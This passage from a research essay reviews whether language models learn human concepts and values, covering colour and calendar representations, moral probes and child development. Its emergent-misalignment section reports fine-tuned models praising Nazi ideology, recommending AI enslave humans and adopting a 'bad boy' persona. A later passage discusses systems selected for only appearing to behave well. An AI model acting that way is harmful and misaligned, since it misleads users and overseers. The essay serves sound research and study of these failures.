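The division isn't absolute, because text preserves some of the structure of perception, at least for colour. Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colours in much the way people perceive them. This arrangement also resembles one the researchers calculated from which colours appear together in photographs.

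Models also do not always match people on abstract concepts, where the senses seem to matter less. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two experiments in which people had listed properties of concepts. It found a large and consistent difference in how people and models connected abstract concepts to experience. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier result about emotion, because a participant asked to rate emotion is told which property to consider, whereas one asked to list properties has to think of it.

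### Same and different

"Same" and "different" resemble number words because they don't depend on what the objects look like: two shoes can match, and so can two cups. In 2014 Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner tested whether children can compare such relations. The children saw a matching pair (AA) and had to choose another matching pair (BB) over a mismatched one (CD). Those under four failed, even with initial feedback, but some kinds of experience with words helped.

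Vision networks have trouble with an easier task, judging whether two shapes in one picture are the same. Junkyung Kim and colleagues reported in 2018 that standard networks found this very hard to learn. Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found in 2023 that some transformers could do it almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar kinds of shapes, after learning from a large collection of images and then training on the task. But Christie and Gentner's task also requires the child to see that AA and BB are alike even though they share no shapes.

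### Circles for days and months

Days and months are closer to number because they have a fixed order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both in circles, in calendar order. The paper also concluded that models calculate with these circles, but Feucht and colleagues later disputed that conclusion for Llama 3.1 8B.

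Karkada and colleagues' theory of waves in word embeddings also explains these circles. March appears near April about as often as August appears near September, once we adjust for how common each word is. In a table of these adjusted frequencies, each month's row is therefore the previous month's row shifted by one place, wrapping around from December to January. The strongest patterns in such a table are waves that fit a whole number of times into the year. For month t, the slowest wave has two equally strong versions, cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

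Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts that models will represent them along an open curve, and large language models do. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and derives the sphere on which language models represent objects in the night sky.

This explains why different models arrange the months in the same circle without learning how a calendar works. The models also agree with people in a sense, because the patterns come from how people write about the year, but this agreement may be limited to the order of the months.

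Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the weekday circle represents time continuously. If it did, late on Monday should lie well towards Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.

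The researchers also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's vector around the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one or two hours. The circle therefore behaves like seven separate points, and the model stores the time of day elsewhere. Engels and colleagues had seen signs of continuous time in the small shifts, but these shifts apparently don't affect the model's predictions about time.

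### Shared data and similarity scores

Models could also agree because they learn from the same human records. People choose what to photograph and write the captions. Two models trained on these records may both group dogs together because people often photograph and name dogs, whether or not every capable mind would group them that way. As with number, researchers would have to change the training data to separate the influence of the world from that of the people who recorded it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them.

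Similarity scores also can't show what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. If a network's activity rises with the number of dots in a picture, and pictures with more dots also contain more ink, the activity might represent number, ink or some mixture. A second network with the same pattern would match the first in all three cases. Researchers who study number vary dot size and area separately for this reason, but a collection of captioned photographs has no such control.

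Even perfect agreement on nearest neighbours would not show that two learners both represent exact numbers. Suppose one learner represents the numbers from 1 to 100 exactly, and another has only noisy magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, so it can't tell 36 from 37. If a researcher averages out the noise, the two numbers closest to 36 are 35 and 37 for both learners. The learners also share the same two nearest neighbours for every other number except 2, where 1 and 4 tie for second place on the logarithmic scale. With k = 2, they would therefore score almost 1.

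## Experiments on how models represent human values

Two learners can agree about which things are similar without sharing a concept of exact number. That agreement might still help one learn from the other, including about values. A value concept is a representation of what people consider good, fair, harmful and so on, as distinct from a motive to act on it. A test of values in a language model can therefore measure whether the model represents what people value, whether its own judgments match theirs, or whether it acts on those values. For example, a test could check whether the model predicts that most people would condemn shoplifting, whether it condemns shoplifting when asked for its own verdict, or whether it refuses to help someone shoplift.

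### Learning values from human-like similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a learner that groups actions as people do picks up human values faster and more safely. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or buying a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the actions were.

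A simple learning program then played a game of 1,000 steps. At each step it could choose from ten actions, and its reward was the average human rating of the one it chose, plus a little noise. To predict the rewards of actions it hadn't tried, it used a fixed table of similarities taken from a language model. A simplified version of the prediction is a weighted average:

predicted rating = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂) / (s₁ + s₂),

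where r₁ and r₂ are the ratings of two actions it has tried, and s₁ and s₂ are their similarities to the new one. Suppose stealing the quarter earned 10 and buying coffee earned 80, and the new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. If the table gives this a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to buying coffee, the program predicts 24 and avoids it. If the table has the similarities the other way round, perhaps because taxis and coffee are both things people pay for, the program predicts 66 and may try it.

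The researchers measured how well each table matched people's judgments with a Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which two sources rank the 1,225 pairs of actions. The 20 language models scored between 0.06 and 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the learning phase, the program had to choose among 25 new actions without any further feedback. The table below shows how strongly a better match went with better performance on the morality ratings:

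| Measure of performance | Correlation while learning | Correlation with new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the chosen actions | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Number of actions rated below 50 | 0.14 | −0.69 |

Programs with more human-like tables chose better actions in both phases, but they also chose slightly more bad ones while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that many of these were rated just under 50, and that the same programs chose far fewer of the worst actions. The claim that human-like representations make learning safer therefore depends on considering the severity of the mistakes as well as their number. The average ratings followed the same pattern for eight of the nine other qualities tested, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The exception was how difficult an action is, which may depend too much on who is doing it.

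A better match could simply mean that the language model is better. To check, the researchers gradually mixed people's similarity ratings into each model's table, and performance improved for every model. They also built a table based only on the length of the descriptions. The program chose 594 bad actions while learning the morality ratings with this table, compared with 38 when it used people's similarities. However, people may rate theft and refusing to pay as similar partly because both are wrong, in which case the human table would already contain some of the moral judgments that the program had to learn.

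This experiment measures knowledge of what people value. The program acted on the ratings only because the researchers used them as its reward, and it favored long descriptions just as readily when length earned the reward. When Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models choose the actions directly, most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, and the correlation between human-like similarities and average rating fell to 0.10. The models had so little left to learn that the task could hardly show a benefit from human-like similarities.

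### Inferring values from a misunderstood choice

People rarely rate everything they do, so a system may have to infer their values from their behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the observer is wrong about how a person understands the situation.

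In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose people who think they can reach both places choose their favourite 95% of the time. Alice goes to the restaurant on two days. On the third day the courtyard gate is open, and she goes to the bakery. An observer who starts with even odds and assumes that she knew about the building compares the probability of these three choices under each preference:

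- Prefers the bakery: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002
- Prefers the restaurant: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045

This observer gives only a 5% chance that Alice prefers the bakery. A more careful observer also allows a 50% chance that she didn't know about the building, in which case she had no choice on the first two days:

- Prefers the bakery: (0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 1) × 0.95 ≈ 0.476
- Prefers the restaurant: (0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 1) × 0.05 ≈ 0.048

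The chance that she prefers the bakery is now 91%, on exactly the same evidence. In general, the careful observer computes

P(R, T | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) × P(R, T),

where R is what the person values, T is how she thinks the world works, and ζ is what she did. The usual method fixes T at the truth and infers only R.

Rane and colleagues compared the two methods in small mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't notice. The usual method was confidently wrong about walkers who could reach their favourite goal in only one of three mazes, while the joint method was right. Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% were right about this case and at least 98% about the other three. People's average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the usual method's, but four cases are too few to draw a strong conclusion from the difference.

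The researchers also derived an upper limit on how much an observer who copies the inferred values could lose. The limit contains the factor γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a misunderstanding could lead to much larger losses in tasks that require looking far ahead.

In this work too, the observer has to learn what Alice values but doesn't have to share her taste. The work is also more about beliefs than concepts, because Alice understands what an unlocked building is. A closer case of mismatched concepts would be a two-knower who hands over a fistful of pennies when asked for five. An observer who assumed that she understood "five" might conclude that she was generous. The joint method would also need to be given the possible misunderstandings. In Rane and colleagues' mazes,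 the only possible misunderstanding was overlooking the shortcuts, and the researchers built it into the method.

### Moral directions inside language models

During training, language models learn a great deal about what people value. Researchers looking for this knowledge often start from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later.

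In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. Using about 200 short scenarios for each of the five original concerns, they found the direction in each model's vectors that separated each concern from the rest. They then tested whether these directions generalised to new data, Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns.

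Every direction passed in all seven models before post-training, so predicting text was enough for the models to learn the distinctions. The threshold was low, however. Given one post with the label and one from a comparison set, a direction had to rank them correctly just over 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The effects of post-training varied by model. It made the direction for care distinguish posts more clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, but made all five directions less clear in Qwen2.5-7B.

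The researchers also pushed the models' vectors along each direction while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push. The Reddit test measures a kind of knowledge, namely whether a model recognises the concerns that people see in a text. The questionnaire is closer to a test of agreement, because its questions are about what the model itself considers important. Neither test measures what a model does when a value is at stake.

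In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson studied how six moral concerns relate to one another in three OLMo models. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from similar neutral ones. The probes' directions would have a cosine similarity of 1 if the models used a single detector for all moral content, and about 0 if the concerns were unrelated. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore have something in common, although Reblitz-Richardson allows that it could be emotional charge rather than morality.

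The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The probes showed no sign of this grouping, but the test could not have produced a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold. Six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for its own two concerns as with those for a mismatched pair, but most of it lay outside both concerns' directions. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remainder as representing the conflict itself, but it might also reflect other differences between sentences about dilemmas and neutral ones.

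These probes test only a limited kind of knowledge. A probe that separates moral sentences from neutral ones can detect that a sentence involves care without detecting whether the nurse did the right thing. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the sentences from a few human examples, so some of the distinctions may come from that model rather than from people.

### Moral judgments in six languages

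People disagree about values much more than they do about numbers, so it matters whose judgments a model matches. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave moral dilemmas to 13 models in six languages and asked whether each action was permissible. For one set of dilemmas, native speakers of each language had supplied the reference answers. The models' scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, were:

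| Language | Agreement with native speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences, because the dilemmas already existed in every language. On another set, written and judged by Chinese speakers, the models' answers matched the Chinese answers slightly better when the dilemmas were in Russian than in Chinese, so models don't always do best in the language the judgments came from.

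The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, most often explained its verdicts by weighing consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed to duty more often. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgments without making its moral reasoning more local.

This study measures agreement, and a low score has several possible causes. A model might understand Hindi poorly, or it might know what Hindi speakers think but give a different verdict, since the question was whether the action was permissible, not what most Hindi speakers would say. Asking both questions would help separate these two explanations. Wynn and colleagues' ratings, for comparison, came only from English speakers in the United States.

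### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing and checking what else changes can show which kinds of conduct the model groups together. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

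The retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, such as praising Nazi ideology or recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, say to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, and people's moral judgments also depend on intention.

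Training on numbers alone could also produce the effect. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and it often chose ones with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instructions, and it began to give malicious answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

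Emergent misalignment also appeared in a model with no post-training, so the model must have learned the links between different kinds of bad conduct from its original training data. These links seem to make general misbehaviour easier to learn than misbehaviour in a single domain. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave in the trained domain alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict that the misbehaviour would spread.

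Of the experiments discussed here, these come closest to measuring whether a model acts on values, though mostly through its written answers to questions. They don't measure what the model represents, since one that reliably gives malicious advice presumably still has some representation of what people count as harmful.

### A moral concept or a type of character

One explanation is that the model has a general concept of bad conduct, and that training it on one kind of bad conduct pushes it towards all the others. Another is that the model has learned from stories and conversations how different types of people talk. A malicious person might write flawed code without a warning, so training on such code makes the model more likely to write as that type of person would on any subject.

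In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second explanation inside GPT-4o. They broke its activity into 2.1 million features and looked for ones that became more active after harmful training. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Some reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers wrote, before answering, that they were playing a "bad boy".

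Other studies support this conclusion. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected to similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions connected with personas before any harmful training. Removing these directions during that training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

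A character can also include traits that aren't immoral. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also became broadly misaligned. There is no reason for a concept of wrongdoing to include bad music alongside cruelty, but a character who enjoys offending people might like both. The models could also be grouping everything people dislike, which would be a much cruder concept than moral wrongness.

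Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the bad behaviour spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training examples, and they reject the idea of a general evil character. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far its vector in the original model lay from the average vector of the training examples. Questions further from that average tended to get less harmful answers from the retrained model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data.

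If one character were responsible, different harmful datasets should also change a model along similar directions. In one OLMo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results conflict with the finding that unrelated domains share one set of persona directions, although the two studies used different methods to find them.

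Li and colleagues also told the original models to be evil, and found almost no correlation on average between distance and harmfulness. But the models differed widely. In the OLMo model, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after harmful training, so it doesn't distinguish the two in that model. A learned character might also well appear more often in situations like those in which the model learned it. The results show that harmfulness spreads unevenly, which is evidence against a complete change of character but not against a partial one.

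The two explanations also overlap, because a model can't portray a villain consistently without representing what people disapprove of. On present evidence, models link many kinds of bad conduct, but at least partly through the kinds of people who engage in it.

A model may keep its knowledge of human values after harmful training. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to stop a model trained on insecure code from giving malicious answers. If the training had erased what the model knew about human values, so few examples could hardly have restored it. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could still switch models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A direct test would be to ask a misaligned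 model to predict how people would rate an action, and then see whether it recommends the action anyway.

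## What the case of number suggests about learning values

Nobody can see or touch the number seven, yet children learn it from groups of objects, such as seven lemons, and from counting rhymes, and language models learn to add from text. If such different learners can both learn a usable version of such an abstract idea, perhaps a system can also learn from data what people mean by "fair" or "harmful". The strength of this analogy depends on how closely learning values resembles learning numbers.

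### The hopeful argument

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, made one version of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth imagines a computer simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they did, so it must contain their values somewhere, but those values would be hard to locate. Trees would also be hard to locate in a molecular simulation of a forest. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise, and researchers have found simple internal patterns for "tree" in networks trained only to predict. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of such networks will also develop a simple representation of human values.

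Developers would then train the system further, using feedback about what people want. A system that already represents human values could score well just by using that representation. Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance of working, and gives alignment by default as a whole about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

The research on number supports the distinction between containing information and having it in a convenient form. A probe could read a number's last digit from a transformer's vectors but not from those of an LSTM trained on the same text. A model might likewise contain a lot of information about values, but not in a simple pattern that a developer or further training could easily use.

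In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems and people must share the concepts they use to understand the world before they can share values. A young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. The child and an adult might both want equal shares and still disagree about whether the glasses hold equal shares. An observer who misses such differences in concepts can also misread what a person wants, as in Rane and colleagues' example of the woman who didn't know she could reach the bakery.

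Rane and colleagues borrow Carey's idea that words begin as placeholders and gradually gain meaning. They see a parallel in models that learn from text first and then connect the words to pictures or to a robot's sensory input. They think language is vital for sharing concepts but not sufficient.

Shared concepts may be necessary for shared values, but they don't guarantee them. The disagreement about juice ends once the child understands volume, but two adults who know exactly how much juice there is may still disagree about whether the thirstier person should get more.

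### Two concepts of "fair"

Suppose a system has to learn the meaning of "fair" from examples in which two children pick bananas and then get cookies as a reward. It could learn either of two rules:

- **Equal shares:** each child gets C / 2 cookies.
- **Shares by merit:** each child gets C × w / W cookies.

Here C is the number of cookies, w is the number of bananas that child picked, and W is the number both children picked together.

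| Case | Bananas picked | Cookies | Equal shares | Shares by merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 and 6 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Training | 9 and 9 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| New | 12 and 3 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 |

If the children in every training case picked the same number of bananas, w / W is always one half and the rules always agree. No number of such examples would help a learner choose between them. A Bayesian learner would keep whatever preference it started with, perhaps for the shorter rule.

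The first few number words also fit a number system that later starts over, but larger sets soon rule that system out because people who can count all label them the same way. People disagree about how to label the case of 12 and 3 bananas, which would otherwise distinguish the two concepts of fairness just as well.

*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015) compared how children from three cultures divided the rewards of joint work. Children from a modern Western society divided them in proportion to each child's contribution. Children from an African pastoralist society governed by its elders ignored merit. Children from an egalitarian, partly hunter-gatherer African society shared more equally than either of the other groups, and merit played only a small part. By contrast, Tsimane' children learn to count through the same stages as children in industrialised countries, though later, and acquire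 the same number concepts.

Dedekind proved that any two systems satisfying his axioms for the whole numbers have the same structure, so learners who grasp all the axioms end up with the same whole numbers. No comparable theorem settles what "fair" means. A child can also work out much of what "six" means from its position after "five" in the counting list, whereas "fair" has only looser connections to words such as "deserve" and "cheat". People's values also change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, concludes that this makes alignment unstable and that developers will need to keep checking a system throughout its lifetime.

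The contrast is not absolute, since almost everyone condemns cruelty for fun, and a system could learn such cases from nearly any group of people. It could also learn both concepts of fairness, and which people tend to use each. That would be a good representation of what people value, but it wouldn't determine how the system should divide the cookies.

### Feedback that records approval

If a child hands over six lemons when asked for five, anyone can match the lemons to the fingers of one hand and find one left over. There is no such check for fairness, and usually the only sign of an unfair division is that somebody objects. Developers often train language models on human feedback by having people rank a model's answers and rewarding answers like those ranked highest. The rankings record what people approved of, which may differ from what they would call fair if they knew all the facts.

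For example, suppose raters who believe in merit judge 1,000 divisions of cookies. In 50 cases the children did unequal work, but the raters overlook this and approve equal shares. A system that has learned the merit rule will predict 950 ratings correctly, while one that has learned what raters approve of, including when they overlook the work, will predict all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second system. If the 50 mistakes were random, neither system could predict them, and the merit rule would do as well as any other.

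Wentworth's argument depends on something like the random case. The feedback must be accurate enough to lead the system to its representation of human values, but too noisy for the system to learn how the raters really decide. Wentworth concedes that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. Meeting both could be harder with more capable systems, because a system that gets better at predicting people also gets better at predicting raters.

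Rane and colleagues add that feedback acts on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how it changes a system's concepts or whether it encourages human-like ones. An adult who praised a two-knower for repeating the last word of a count would likewise be rewarding a routine that the child doesn't understand. The adult can check whether the child understands by asking for seven lemons. Testing a concept of fairness in the same way requires people to agree on the right answer.

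### Do infants prefer helpers?

Infants start with some ability to track quantity. Whether they have a similar starting point for values is much less certain.

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn (who refined the Give-N task) and Paul Bloom reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) that infants aged 6 and 10 months judge others by their behavior. The infants watched a character try to climb a hill while a helper pushed it up or a hinderer pushed it down. They preferred the helper to the hinderer, the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer. The researchers suggested that this ability might be a biological adaptation and a foundation for moral thought.

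Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants and analyzed results from 567, who were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Only 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. When the climber was an inanimate object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance. They conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

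This is strong evidence about the hill experiment, but other methods have given different results. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene with a ball and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, which may be a more sensitive test.

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies videos of one grey ball pushing another up or down a slope. The babies looked at the helping video for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering video for 30.1 seconds. They showed no reliable preference when the second ball didn't move by itself and so looked like an object. A repeat with the self-moving balls gave almost the same result, but the researchers lost access to newborns before they could repeat the control. Each group had only 18 babies, and looking longer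 at an event doesn't mean approving of it. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether infants' earliest responses are moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) explores another possibility, that infants might take helping as a sign that two characters are close.

Networks can acquire a rough sense of number without having one built in, so a lack of inborn moral knowledge in infants wouldn't make value concepts any harder for a network to learn. The dispute over what infants are born with matters more for motivation. If infants are drawn to helpers, children have some of the motive to be kind before they have the concept of kindness. A model trained on text starts without that attraction and learns how people use the word "kind".

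### Knowing a norm and following it

Children often know what is fair but don't do it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, tested 102 children aged three to eight, giving each one four scented stickers. Some could share them with another child, while others only said how many they should share. Children of all ages said they should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did.

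In a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they evidently hadn't planned to share equally and then given in to temptation. Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm by three but give it more weight as they get older. Self-control may still play a part. In *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, Lee and Song (2022) found that three- and four-year-olds shared more stickers after hearing a story about a character who resisted eating candy.

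Children's ideas of merit show a similar gap. In Kanngiesser and Warneken's *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others* (2012), children aged three and five kept fewer stickers when they had done less work than their partner. Yet few gave their partner more than half, even when the partner had done more work.

Part of the gap may come from children's limited understanding of number. Nadia Chernyak and colleagues report in *Explaining early moral hypocrisy* (2019) that preschoolers' grasp of the cardinal principle statistically accounted for the age-related increase in equal sharing. Limited number knowledge can't easily explain the sticker results above, because Smith and colleagues used only four stickers so that even the youngest children could divide them without advanced counting.

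In *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks* (2016), Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues found another connection, between counting and rewarding work. They told Tsimane' children about a hard worker who had picked 18 bananas and another child who had picked four, then asked them to divide four or ten cookies between the two. Seventeen of the 23 children who could count gave more to the hard worker, compared with 14 of the 33 who couldn't. (One passage in the paper gives 19 instead of 14, but the separate results for four and ten cookies add up to 14.) Neither age nor schooling explained the difference, which was statistically reliable only with ten cookies.

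The children who couldn't count probably understood merit. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-year-olds had to hand out one big cookie and one small one, and gave the big one to whoever had contributed more. Children may therefore know that someone deserves more before they can work out how many cookies that person should get.

### Does a good concept make the motive easier to instil?

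A network's ability to learn arithmetic is little evidence of its motives, because arithmetic is useful for almost any goal. A shopkeeper who short-changes customers has to subtract as accurately as an honest one. Knowing what people value is useful in the same way. A con artist needs to know what makes someone seem trustworthy in order to deceive people. Networks' success with number is therefore some evidence that they can learn value concepts, but almost none that they will act on them.

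Defenders of the hopeful argument can reply that a concept only has to make a motive easier to instil, not produce it. On Wentworth's account, a system that already represents human values needs only enough feedback to connect that representation to its choices. A little harmless training was enough to reverse emergent misalignment, which is consistent with this idea.

Studies of children also provide some support. Chernyak, Harris and Cordes (2022), in *A Counting Intervention Promotes Fair Sharing in Preschoolers*, found that number knowledge was linked to fair sharing among 316 children, while working memory and cognitive control were not. Practice with counting also made children share more fairly. So better knowledge can improve conduct, at least in children who already have some wish to be fair. The benefit seems narrow, though. Sohail, Dunfield and Chernyak (2022), in *Dissociable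 Mechanisms for Diverse Prosocial Behaviors*, found that counting skill predicted sharing but not helping.

A good representation of human values could also help a system appear to behave well when it doesn't. Wentworth expects this to be the main way the plan would fail, and points out that it could happen without any intention to deceive. If people keep the systems that seem to behave well, they will also keep those that are best at appearing to behave well. The cookie example illustrates another difficulty. A system might understand both concepts of fairness perfectly, but if all its feedback came from cases of equal work, where the two concepts agree, that feedback wouldn't determine which concept it should act on.

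Even a system that acted on people's actual values might be acting on the wrong ones. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that developers must take seriously the possibility that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that undermine those values. Evolution also gave people a rough sense of number, which is often wrong. But someone who thinks that two piles of pennies are equal can count them and will accept the result. People have no equally accepted way to find out when a moral intuition is mistaken.
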